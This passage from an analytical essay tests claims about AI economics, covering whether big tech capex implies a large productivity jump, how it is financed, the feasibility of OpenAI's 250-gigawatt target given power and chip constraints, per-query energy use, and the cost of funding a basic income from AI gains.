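So the spending makes sense only if the companies expect AI to be about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom. The factor changes little if equipment depreciates by 20 percent a year (2.5) or if capex in 2027 only matches that of 2026 (2.4). It rises to 4.4 if half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and that half continued unchanged (own calculations).

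The factor of 2.7 applies to the AI sector, which Wachter and Wachter put at 3.1 percent of the economy before the boom, so growth on that scale adds about 5 percent to GDP. Calculating from the equipment gives about the same figure. The companies add about $1,050 billion of equipment, and each dollar of it must earn 40 cents a year to cover wear and a 15 percent return. Wachter and Wachter assume that equipment receives a third of the sector's output, so the sector must produce another $1.26 trillion a year, or 4.9 percent of US GDP in 2022. But data centers employ few people, so equipment may receive a larger share. If it received two thirds, the gain would be only 2.5 percent of GDP (own calculations).

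Wachter and Wachter compare their 5 percent figure with Acemoglu's gain of about 0.7 percent and call the difference an order of magnitude. But that 5 percent is for GDP, and Acemoglu's GDP figure is about 1.2 percent, so the gap is closer to a factor of four.

### The scenarios after 2027

To project beyond 2027, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. They chose 50 percent because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, not because they had evidence for it.

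| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 5.4 percent | 8 percent | $441 billion |
| One | 50 percent | 19.7 percent | 19 percent | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25 percent | 58.2 percent | 39 percent | $3,192 billion |

The probability-weighted average gain is about 26 percent (own calculation). They infer from stock prices that each year after 2030 has a 4 percent chance of another jump.

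The last column, which bears most directly on Amodei's claim, shows investment settling above $2 trillion a year only with two further jumps. Without any, it falls well below this year's level, because companies that already own enough equipment only replace what wears out. In the version of the model without delays, investment reaches $1.7 trillion in 2028 in every scenario, since companies prepare for a jump that may not come. So even if today's spending is rational, spending of several trillion dollars a year need not be permanent.

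Wachter and Wachter convert dollars to capacity using $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the middle of Amodei's range, as a construction cost. But Amodei's figure is a yearly cost, so their gigawatt totals are probably about three times too high.

### Beliefs, races and facts

Investment shows what managers believe, but managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and cite the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s, expecting demand that never came. They write that if AI disappoints, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

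Rivalry is the other difficulty, because when the winner takes most of a market, each competitor invests as if it might win, and together they build more than the market needs. Dwarkesh Patel made this point when Amodei asked whether a company gains much by buying $1 trillion of computing a year instead of $300 billion. Patel answered that it does if a competitor is buying $1 trillion.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that each company must expect a large jump. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers can justify more equipment without any gain in what AI can do. This could be true of Oracle, which is the smallest of the five and has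 the highest factor. The calculation can also underestimate AI's productivity, because cautious managers, or companies that keep capacity scarce to protect prices, would invest less than that productivity justifies.

Models of this kind can also produce optimal investment levels far above actual spending. Epoch AI's GATE simulation, for example, put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why actual spending was so much lower.

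### Whether financing is a limit

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors around the world will supply as much money as the companies want at a fixed return. Events in autumn 2026 partly test that assumption.

Until recently, the largest companies paid for data centers out of what their other businesses earned. The four largest spenders' free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was $62 billion over the twelve months to September, 70 percent less than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. In September, one research firm still expected capex to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). By late October, analysts expected the five largest companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow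 in 2026, 2027 and 2028, according to 金融界's account of the S&P figures. S&P's rating arm expects free cash flow to recover only by 2029 (新浪网, *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元*, 2026).

The borrowing this requires is still modest for companies of this size. Analysts expect the five companies' debt, minus their cash, to be $311 billion in 2027, which is less than half the annual cash flow that Moody's reports. Moody's thinks most of them can carry more debt, and sees more of the risk moving to the banks and private credit funds that finance data centers for them. It counts $2.8 trillion of committed spending at the five companies, most of which it does not include in their debt.

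Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have signed contracts to provide $2.5 trillion of future services. That income is less secure than it looks, because about 40 percent of it would come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both lose money.

Shareholders became more doubtful in the autumn. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value after its October results, a record fall for the company, and Meta's shares dropped about 10 percent, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). One cause was slower growth in advertising and online shopping, the businesses whose profits pay for the data centers. Amazon's advertising business had its slowest growth since the company began reporting it separately in 2022, and Amazon's shares fell about 7 percent in after-hours trading. Technology shares had been falling before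 Alphabet and Amazon reported. On October 22 the Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day drop since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

The fall in shares has not visibly reduced spending so far. In late October the four companies lowered the top of their combined plans for 2026 by only $5 billion, because Microsoft's outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend more in 2027. Moody's also expects shortages of chips and power to slow construction next year. This suggests that supply limited spending more than money did in 2026. The companies announced these plans along with the results that sent their shares down, so the plans could not reflect the fall, but Moody's forecast over $1 trillion for 2027 about a month later.

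The extrapolated trend would be much harder to finance. If cash flow grows 20 percent a year, the four companies would have to raise $0.6 trillion from outside in 2027, $1.5 trillion in 2028 and $3.2 trillion in 2029 (own calculation). US companies together sell roughly $2 trillion of bonds a year. Lenders could hardly supply such sums unless AI revenue was already arriving on a similar scale, and Amodei is unsure when it will. In the same interview, which Fortune (2026) also reported, he said that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after AI matches a "country of geniuses," or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. He said Anthropic does not buy more computing because of this uncertainty, since a company that expects the revenue even a year too early could go bankrupt.

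## The claim that AI will need hundreds of gigawatts

Amodei calculated his trillions from gigawatts of data center capacity, the unit that most of the industry uses. The largest such figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who reportedly told employees in September 2025 that the company was aiming for 250 gigawatts by 2033. Denning (2025), in *Altman's AI Power Grab Is Tone Deaf and Infeasible*, compares this to about a third of peak demand on the US grid, and Colvin (2025) compares it to half of the highest load Europe has ever recorded.

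OpenAI's deals so far are much smaller than the goal. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张) lists contracts for 6 gigawatts with Oracle, most of it still in development, and 2 gigawatts with Amazon. *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also arranged to buy 3.2 gigawatts from Georgia Power for a site in Georgia. *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a planned 10-gigawatt site. If none of these overlap, they come to about 21 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the goal (own calculation).

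### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A gigawatt figure for a data center may refer to its IT power, its total peak power or the capacity of its grid connection. Epoch AI counts IT power, the most that a site's computers can draw. It estimates that cooling and other equipment add 20 to 40 percent at peak. The grid connection is usually larger still, because operators ask for spare capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard et al., 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that data centers draw on average about half the power their connections allow.

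Running 250 gigawatts of equipment at full power all year would use 250 × 8.76 = 2,190 terawatt-hours (own calculation), about half of US electricity use and 7 percent of the world's. This is consistent with Denning's comparison, because peak US demand is roughly 1.6 times the average. But if Altman meant the size of the grid connections, and OpenAI used half of it, the total would be about 1,100 terawatt-hours. It is unclear from news accounts which he meant, so the claim is already uncertain by a factor of two.

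### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects in its central case that data centers worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. In November the agency projected roughly 1,000 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Enlit World reports an IEA figure of 465 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centers alone. For the United States, the main forecasts come from Berkeley Lab and from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

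| Forecast for 2030 | Area | Terawatt-hours | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2026 | world | 950 | 108 gigawatts |
| Euronews, on the IEA's November outlook | world | about 1,000 | 114 gigawatts |
| Enlit World, AI-focused data centers only | world | 465 | 53 gigawatts |
| Smith and colleagues, central case | United States | 649 | 74 gigawatts |
| Smith and colleagues, full range | United States | 521 to 843 | 59 to 96 gigawatts |
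| EPRI, full range | United States | about 390 to 800 | 45 to 91 gigawatts |

(The last column is own calculation. Smith and colleagues give EPRI's range in terawatt-hours.)

Smith and colleagues base their forecast on market researchers' estimates of server and chip shipments. They assume that AI servers last five years, add up how many will be running, and multiply the number of each type by its average power and by the overhead for cooling. In their model, AI servers use 357 terawatt-hours a year. This is close to a rough estimate of 330 terawatt-hours, based on nearly 19 million AI servers drawing an average of about 2 kilowatts each, or 38 gigawatts in total (own calculation).

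The US and world forecasts are hard to reconcile. Smith and colleagues' central case for the United States, 649 terawatt-hours, is 68 percent of the IEA's world total, although the IEA's early 2025 projections put the US share at about 45 percent. At a 45 percent share, that figure implies about 1,430 terawatt-hours worldwide (own calculation). Part of the gap arises because Smith and colleagues place all the custom AI chips designed by Google, Amazon and Meta in the United States, since the shipment data do not show where these chips go. With 15 percent fewer chips, their forecast falls to 578 terawatt-hours, still well above 45 percent of the IEA's total.

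Data centers' share of US electricity is less certain than their consumption in terawatt-hours. Smith and colleagues' central case is 11.8 percent of US use in 2030, based on a North American Electric Reliability Corporation forecast that total use will reach about 5,500 terawatt-hours. The IEA expects US demand to grow by nearly 2 percent a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. At that rate, total use would be about 4,600 terawatt-hours in 2030, and the same data centers would use 14 percent of it (own calculation).

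Even so, these forecasts for 2030 agree to within a factor of about 1.5. In all of them, data centers draw less than 250 gigawatts on average that year. The IEA's forecast has been stable since April 2025, when *Energy demand from AI* put it at 945 terawatt-hours, while EPRI raised its projections by about 60 percent in two years. But data centers need more grid capacity than they use on average. If they use half of it, Smith and colleagues' central case requires 148 gigawatts of grid connections in the United States alone.

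### The cost of a gigawatt

The Ohio project would cost more than $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Stargate, OpenAI's venture with Oracle and SoftBank, has about 7 gigawatts planned for more than $400 billion (Quartz, 2026), or about $57 billion per gigawatt. Goldman Sachs's assumptions give about $45 billion per gigawatt. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an Epoch AI estimate of $35 billion for the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses. If that estimate covers the site's present capacity of about one gigawatt, its cost per gigawatt is the lowest of the four, probably because Amazon designs its own chips.

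Some announced prices are far lower. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins 2026) reports a price of $30 billion for the 3.2 gigawatts in Georgia, or about $9 billion a gigawatt. Goldman Sachs assumes $15 billion a gigawatt for the data center building alone, so the $30 billion almost certainly leaves out the chips.

At $50 billion a gigawatt, 250 gigawatts of data centers would cost $12.5 trillion, more than a third of a year's US GDP. Wallstreetcn's *Will the 250GW data center be completed by 2033?* (2025) reaches the same total by multiplying 250 by the cost of a one-gigawatt nuclear power plant, which it also puts at $50 billion. Its $12.5 trillion therefore covers only the electricity supply, and building both would cost $25 trillion. If chips and other equipment make up 80 percent of a data center's cost and last five years, replacing them would cost another $2 trillion a year (own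 calculations).

### Whether money, chips and power agree

If the claims about spending, chips and electricity are all roughly right, each should imply about the same number of new gigawatts a year.

| Starting point | Conversion | New gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four largest spenders in 2026, $740 billion | $45 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt | 15 to 16 |
| Nvidia's data center sales, $375 billion a year | $80,500 and 3 kilowatts a chip | 14 |
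| All AI computing, if Nvidia has 75 percent of it | same | 19 |
| Growth in world data center use to 2030, 93 terawatt-hours a year | half of each connection in use | 21 |
| Growth in US connections to 2030 | given by Smith and colleagues | 17 |

(Own calculations, except the last row.)

The results agree well, all lying between 14 and 21 gigawatts. The first three rows all use prices from Goldman Sachs, so they are not independent, but the fourth uses no prices. Capex includes some spending on things other than data centers and leaves out smaller buyers, and these errors partly cancel.

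OpenAI estimated its capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to a memo described by Quartz (2026). To reach 250 gigawatts in 2033, the company would have to add an average of 31 gigawatts a year, one and a half to two times what the whole industry builds annually now (own calculation).

### OpenAI's budget and its goal

Growth from 1.9 to 250 gigawatts in eight years is 84 percent a year. On that path OpenAI would have about 40 gigawatts in 2030 (own calculation), and its budget would roughly cover the computing it needs through that year. OpenAI told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, but the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). At Dylan Patel's price of $10 billion to rent a gigawatt for a year, $856 billion buys 86 gigawatt-years, and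 the path requires 84 from 2026 through 2030 (own calculation). The close match is partly luck, since at Amodei's upper price of $15 billion the budget buys only 57 gigawatt-years.

The budget also depends on outside money. OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion of cash by 2030, according to Shilov's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026).

Most of the growth would come after 2030. From 2031 through 2033, the path requires another 460 gigawatt-years, which would cost $4.6 trillion at the lower price. The cost for 2033 alone would be $2.5 trillion, or fifty times OpenAI's current annualized revenue. OpenAI would have to add 114 gigawatts that year, about seven times what the four largest spenders are buying with their 2026 capex (own calculations).

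Chips are a similar constraint. At 3 kilowatts each, 250 gigawatts can power 83 million chips, and if chips last five years, OpenAI would have to replace 17 million a year. 3DTested's *OpenAI’s colossal AI data center targets* gives 30 million a year, which fits if the chips use less power or wear out sooner. In the data that Smith and colleagues use for the whole United States, the market researcher IDC forecasts that chipmakers will ship 19 million AI accelerators in 2030, up from about seven million in 2024. OpenAI would therefore need roughly 90 to 160 percent of the 2030 shipments each year (own calculation).

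Chip counts are a poor unit for such forecasts. Since Smith and colleagues' previous report, IDC has cut its estimate of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Forecasts in gigawatts are more stable because a chip's power use grows roughly with its size.

### Power plants and grid connections

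Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle as the largest AI data center now operating, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. It has passed Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site with about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so Colossus 2 may be the larger. The five largest sites under construction will total 9.1 gigawatts when they are completed in 2027 and 2028. Altman's goal is about 240 times New Carlisle's power (own calculations).

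Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Utilities add power more slowly. Georgia Power will deliver its 3.2 gigawatts in stages from 2028 to 2032, or about 0.6 gigawatts a year. At that pace, OpenAI would need about 50 such projects under way at once to add 31 gigawatts a year (own calculation).

Growth in electricity use shows how much new demand whole countries can meet. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) reports that use is rising by close to 2 percent in the United States this year and 5.5 percent in China. With annual use of 4,200 terawatt-hours in the United States and about 10,000 in China, that adds 10 and 63 gigawatts of average load, respectively. Data centers that add 31 gigawatts of constant load a year would need three times as much new electricity as this year's US growth and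 half as much as China's. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) reports that world demand is growing 3.6 percent, or about 120 gigawatts of average load (own calculations).

The United States adds roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, and China more than 400. Most of this is solar and wind power, which on average delivers a third of its rated output or less. Meeting an extra 31 gigawatts of constant load each year would therefore take about 100 gigawatts of new solar and wind capacity a year, twice the total capacity the United States adds now, plus storage (own calculation). China already builds on this scale, so the limit is how fast particular countries can build.

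Many developers plan to avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power. A third of planned US data centers would do so, mostly with natural gas, according to a Cleanview study described in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. But a data center without a grid connection needs spare generators, and the IEA estimates that it must build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Supplying 250 gigawatts this way would therefore take 325 to 425 gigawatts of gas plants (own calculation). The agency expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to serve data centers by 2030. In the Taipei Times (2025) version of his column, Denning calls it infeasible to build enough gas plants for Altman's goal in under a decade.

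Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers cannot expand as fast. Buyers of large turbines and transformers now wait roughly two to five years, and a new connection to a crowded grid can take as long. Chips are also in short supply. Nvidia's chief executive says supply meets about 70 percent of demand, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least through the end of 2027.

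Requests to utilities are a poor guide to what companies will build, because developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centers would together need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. According to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), the IEA warned in November that the rush of data center investment is pushing grids toward their limits. However, data centers strain the places where they cluster much more than the world's energy supply. In the same IEA outlook, air conditioning and other cooling account for more than 40 percent of the growth in world energy demand to 2035.

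### The energy of a single query

Other claims about AI's electricity use start from the amount used to answer one chatbot question. For years the usual figure was 3 watt-hours, about ten times the figure for a web search. In 2009 Google wrote that a search used 0.3 watt-hours. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much money as an ordinary search. Later that year the researcher Alex de Vries got the 3 watt-hour figure by multiplying the two numbers, which treated Hennessy's ratio of costs as a ratio of electricity use. He found support in an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT's servers used at most 2.9 watt-hours per request.

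Companies then published lower numbers. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how OpenAI had measured it. In August Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, including idle machines and cooling, and said this was 33 times lower than a year earlier. A more recent IEA estimate is that if AI answered all conventional internet searches with simple text, it would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. With about 5 trillion searches a year, that is less than 0.8 watt-hours each (own calculation), which is compatible with both companies' numbers.

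In July 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they used

2.5 billion × 0.34 watt-hours ÷ 24 hours ≈ 35 megawatts on average (own calculation).

That is about 2 percent of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI reported for the year. Even if the prompts had used the old figure of 3 watt-hours each, they would have accounted for only a sixth of it.

### What uses the rest

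Some of the difference arises because 1.9 gigawatts is capacity rather than average use. If OpenAI's data centers drew half of their capacity on average, they used about 950 megawatts. Smith and colleagues assume that training (teaching a model before anyone uses it) took about 35 percent of the power of AI servers in 2024. At that share, OpenAI would have used about 330 megawatts for training and 620 for running its models, including 35 for simple prompts (own calculations).

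A small number of demanding requests could account for much of the remainder. The IEA reports that generating video, long reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. If 1 percent of the 2.5 billion prompts each used 340 watt-hours, a thousand times the average, they would draw 350 megawatts, ten times what all the prompts would draw at the average rate. The prompt count also excludes requests that companies send to OpenAI's models through their own software. One instruction to a coding agent may trigger hundreds of calls to the model.

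Idle capacity matters as well. Operators must have enough servers for the busiest hour, so Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will do only 20 percent of their maximum work in 2030. A server that is switched on but idle still draws about 20 percent of its rated power. Suppose it draws all of its rated power when busy. Its average is then

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36

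of the rated power, and 0.16 of that, nearly half, goes to waiting (own calculation). If both assumptions rise from 20 to 30 percent, Smith and colleagues' forecast for all US data centers rises by 21 percent, more than for any other single change they tested. Few outsiders have measurements of either quantity.

Cooling explains little, since Smith and colleagues estimate that cooling and other overheads add only about 14 percent to the electricity that computers use in AI data centers, and Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours already includes these overheads.

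The per-query figures are probably about right for what they measure, and they are useful to someone worried about the energy used by a simple chatbot request. But they can't be used to work out AI's total energy use, because a median doesn't reflect the few requests that use most of the energy, and no per-query figure includes training.

### Efficiency gains and new uses

AI's total electricity use is the amount of work it does times the energy per unit of work. The IEA estimates that the energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025. If the efficiency gain applied to all of their work, the amount of work must have grown at least 15-fold. AI companies reported three times as many active users, so work per user would have grown about fivefold (own calculation).

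Total electricity use is therefore very sensitive to small differences between how fast the work grows and how fast the energy per task falls. If the energy per task had fallen twelvefold while the work grew 15-fold, electricity use would have risen by 25 percent. The IEA's forecast that use by AI-focused data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030 implies the same yearly rate. These data centers would draw about 105 gigawatts on average in 2033 if their use grew 25 percent a year, and about 450 if it grew 50 percent (own calculation). The IEA expects growth to slow because equipment is scarce and because the companies now depend on outside investors, who could lose confidence. It says growth could be faster after 2030, once manufacturers have caught up.

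AI could thus need hundreds of gigawatts worldwide in the early 2030s, but only if growth continues at close to its 2025 rate. Extending a mainstream forecast also gives hundreds of gigawatts of grid connections. If US data center connections keep growing 22 percent a year after 2030, as they do until then in Smith and colleagues' central case, they will reach about 270 gigawatts in 2033 (own calculation), including data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Berkeley Lab found in 2024 that US data centers' electricity use had tripled over the previous decade, and in the central case it more than triples again in six years.

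OpenAI alone has a target of 250 gigawatts. To meet it, the company would need grid connections as large as those the extended forecast projects for all US data centers combined. It has neither the contracts nor a published budget for the years after 2030. Georgia Power will deliver electricity two to six years after agreeing to supply it, so at that pace OpenAI would have to sign contracts for most of the 250 gigawatts by about 2029.

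## The claim that AI income can replace wages

If AI companies do sell trillions of dollars of computing, much of it will do work that now earns somebody a wage. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei imagined a future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget is balanced" and 20 percent of people have no job. He said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. As a remedy, several technology executives have proposed regularly paying everybody out of the wealth that AI creates. Whether this could work depends mostly on who receives the income from AI's output and how much of it a government can collect.

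### Fast growth with mass unemployment

When Amodei describes 20 percent of people as having no job, he presumably means the unemployment rate, which counts only people who want work and are looking for it. About 40 percent of US adults have no job today, most of them retired, studying or looking after family, so 20 percent of all adults would be about half the current share.

Output equals the number of workers times output per worker. After five years of 10 percent growth, output is 1.10^5 = 1.61 times its starting level. If unemployment rises from 4 to 20 percent over the same years, employment falls to 0.80 ÷ 0.96 = 0.83 of its starting level. Each remaining worker must then produce 1.61 ÷ 0.83 = 1.93 times as much, so output per worker must grow about 14 percent a year (own calculation). US output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since 1947.

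Most of the 14 percent comes from the growth forecast rather than from unemployment, but the two parts of the claim depend on each other. If AI adds 1.8 points a year to productivity growth, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, and unemployment still rises to 20 percent, output would grow about 0.2 percent a year (own calculation), because the loss of workers would cancel nearly all of the productivity gain. Mass unemployment and a boom can occur together only if AI raises productivity far more than that estimate.

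The combination of high unemployment and fast growth has a partial precedent. US unemployment exceeded 14 percent in every year from 1931 to 1940, yet output grew about 10 percent a year from 1934 to 1936 (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). But the economy was then recovering from a collapse and unemployment was falling, whereas Amodei expects unemployment to rise while output grows.

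The boom could also happen in a small part of the economy. According to *Read With Me*, Chiang's notes on an interview at the World Economic Forum, Amodei worries that the economy of some 10 million people, mainly in Silicon Valley, could grow 50 percent a year while everyone else is cut off from it. If that group produced $2 trillion a year and the rest of the country grew 2 percent, national growth would reach 10 percent in about three years (own calculation), but most people could notice little change.

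CNN (2025) objected that Amodei gave no evidence for a related estimate, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. McCrory's finding doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030, but the predicted rise had not begun fourteen months into that period.

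### Whether anyone could buy the output

Total income equals total output, so the money that went to wages goes to owners, lenders and suppliers instead. Goods can remain unsold only if these people neither spend it nor lend it to someone who does. This answers a common objection to the joint claim, that unemployed people could not buy what the machines make.

In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, all the added income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population, who save much of it. Demand could then fall short of what the economy can produce for years, not just in recessions.

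In the extreme 2030 scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32 percent above its path without AI, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages are then 1.32 × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.99 of their level without AI, or 1 percent lower. With unrounded inputs, Korinek and colleagues find wages 0.5 percent higher, so they are essentially unchanged. Capital income is about 81 percent higher. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP in this scenario at $44.4 trillion.

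| US economy in 2030 | Without AI | Extreme scenario | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor income | $20.1 trillion | $20.1 trillion | about zero |
| Capital income | $13.4 trillion | $24.3 trillion | 81 percent |
| GDP | $33.5 trillion | $44.4 trillion | 32 percent |

(Own calculations, in 2025 prices, except GDP in the extreme scenario.)

If the owners of capital spend half of their extra $10.9 trillion, companies, governments and foreigners must buy another $5.5 trillion of output, or some of it will go unsold. That $5.5 trillion is nearly as much as all US private investment today.

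In this scenario, however, investment would have to be much larger than that. The capital stock ends up 56 percent above its path without AI. The scenario's figures for capital income and the return on capital imply that capital starts at about 3.6 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth two years of GDP, or $67 trillion. Building it in four years would take about $17 trillion a year on top of ordinary investment (own calculation). This would require drastic cuts in consumption or enormous borrowing from abroad. Korinek and colleagues assume a fixed relation between the return on capital and its supply and do not model saving, which is probably why the required investment is so high. If companies could add only part of that capital, GDP would rise less and total wages would end up below their path without AI.

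### Who loses when total wages stay the same

Total wages are unchanged, but some workers gain a lot and others lose a lot. Cognitive workers, who are about 62 percent of the workforce, have hourly pay 11.5 percent lower than it would have been and 21.5 percent fewer jobs. As a group, they lose about 31 percent of their earnings (0.885 × 0.785 ≈ 0.69). Wages in other occupations, such as nursing and construction, rise by a third, and those workers together gain nearly as much as the cognitive workers lose.

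Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up for cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be $4 trillion a year, or about $38,000 for each of the roughly 105 million people in cognitive occupations in 2026 (own calculation). A payment of $1,000 a month would cover about a third of that amount.

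Some of the losses are probably larger than in the model, which assumes that a displaced programmer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage at once. In past studies Korinek and colleagues cite, displaced workers who found new jobs earned 10 to 20 percent less, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

The gains from capital are also concentrated. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites estimates of 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Most people own too few shares for an 81 percent rise in capital income to make up for a lost wage.

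### The cost of a public income

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The usual American proposal is $1,000 a month. For 270 million adults it costs

$12,000 × 270 million = $3.24 trillion a year (own calculation),

or 9.8 percent of GDP.

| Compared with | Amount a year | Cost of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | $16.4 trillion | 20 percent |
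| Federal spending, fiscal 2025 | $7 trillion | 46 percent |
| Federal revenue, fiscal 2025 | about $5.2 trillion | 62 percent |
| Corporate profits before tax | somewhat over $4 trillion | about three quarters |
| Social Security and Medicare | about $3 trillion | 110 percent |
| Revenue from Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers | about $125 billion | 26 times |

(Own calculations. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, gives the spending figure. Revenue, profits and the two benefit programs are round figures.)

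So $1,000 a month would replace about a fifth of what employers now pay. Replacing all of it would cost half of GDP.

The gross cost overstates how much money the program moves between people, because most people would pay some of it back in tax. If a flat tax of 9.8 percent on all income paid for the program, someone with $50,000 would pay about $5,000, receive $12,000 and gain $7,000. Someone with $300,000 would pay about $29,500, receive the same $12,000 and lose $17,500. If incomes have a Gini coefficient of 0.42 and follow a log-normal distribution, as economists often assume, only about 30 percent of the money moves from one person to another, for a net cost of around $1 trillion, or 3 percent of GDP (own calculation).

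The gross cost matters too, because tax rates must rise enough to collect the full amount, which weakens the incentive to earn. The net cost climbs toward the gross cost as wages disappear, because people with no other income cannot pay any of it back. The $1 trillion estimate therefore applies to today's economy, not to one in which AI has replaced most workers.

Paying only people who lose their jobs would cost less than paying everyone. At 20 percent unemployment, about 34 million Americans would be looking for work, and paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost about $1 trillion gross (own calculation). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends starting with this kind of support, by expanding unemployment insurance at 10 percent unemployment. It considers a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

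Money also replaces only part of what a job provides. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans who were asked to imagine robots doing almost every job. Two thirds thought this would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get income in such a world, 39 percent chose guaranteed public jobs and 31 percent chose a universal payment.

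### Taxing the gains

In the extreme scenario, the extra capital income would be about $7.7 trillion a year after subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Paying everyone $1,000 a month would require a 42 percent tax on that income (own calculation).

The federal government would collect much less under current law. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it taxes income from new investment at about 10 percent, because of generous deductions, and income from existing assets and unusually high profits at about 28 percent. Assuming an even split between these two kinds of income and some evasion, they arrive at an overall rate of 15 percent. At that rate, the $7.7 trillion would yield about $1.2 trillion, a little over a third of the cost (own calculation).

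The same tax rate can be used to test Amodei's balanced budget. Five years of 10 percent growth would add $20 trillion to today's GDP. Taxing all of that increase at 15 percent would raise federal revenue from $5.2 trillion to $8.2 trillion, enough to cover today's $7 trillion of spending. The $1.2 trillion surplus would again pay for only a little over a third of the public income (own calculation). Amodei's scenario can therefore balance the budget, but it can't also fund $1,000 a month for everyone unless tax rates rise.

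One of the taxes Amodei has suggested is a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. Axios wrote that it could raise trillions of dollars. Raising $1 trillion a year at 3 percent would require $33 trillion in revenue, equal to all of US GDP. If AI companies' customers pay $250 billion a year, the tax raises $7.5 billion, or $28 for each adult (own calculation). The Axios claim is off by two orders of magnitude as an annual figure today, and could hold only for a total over many years.

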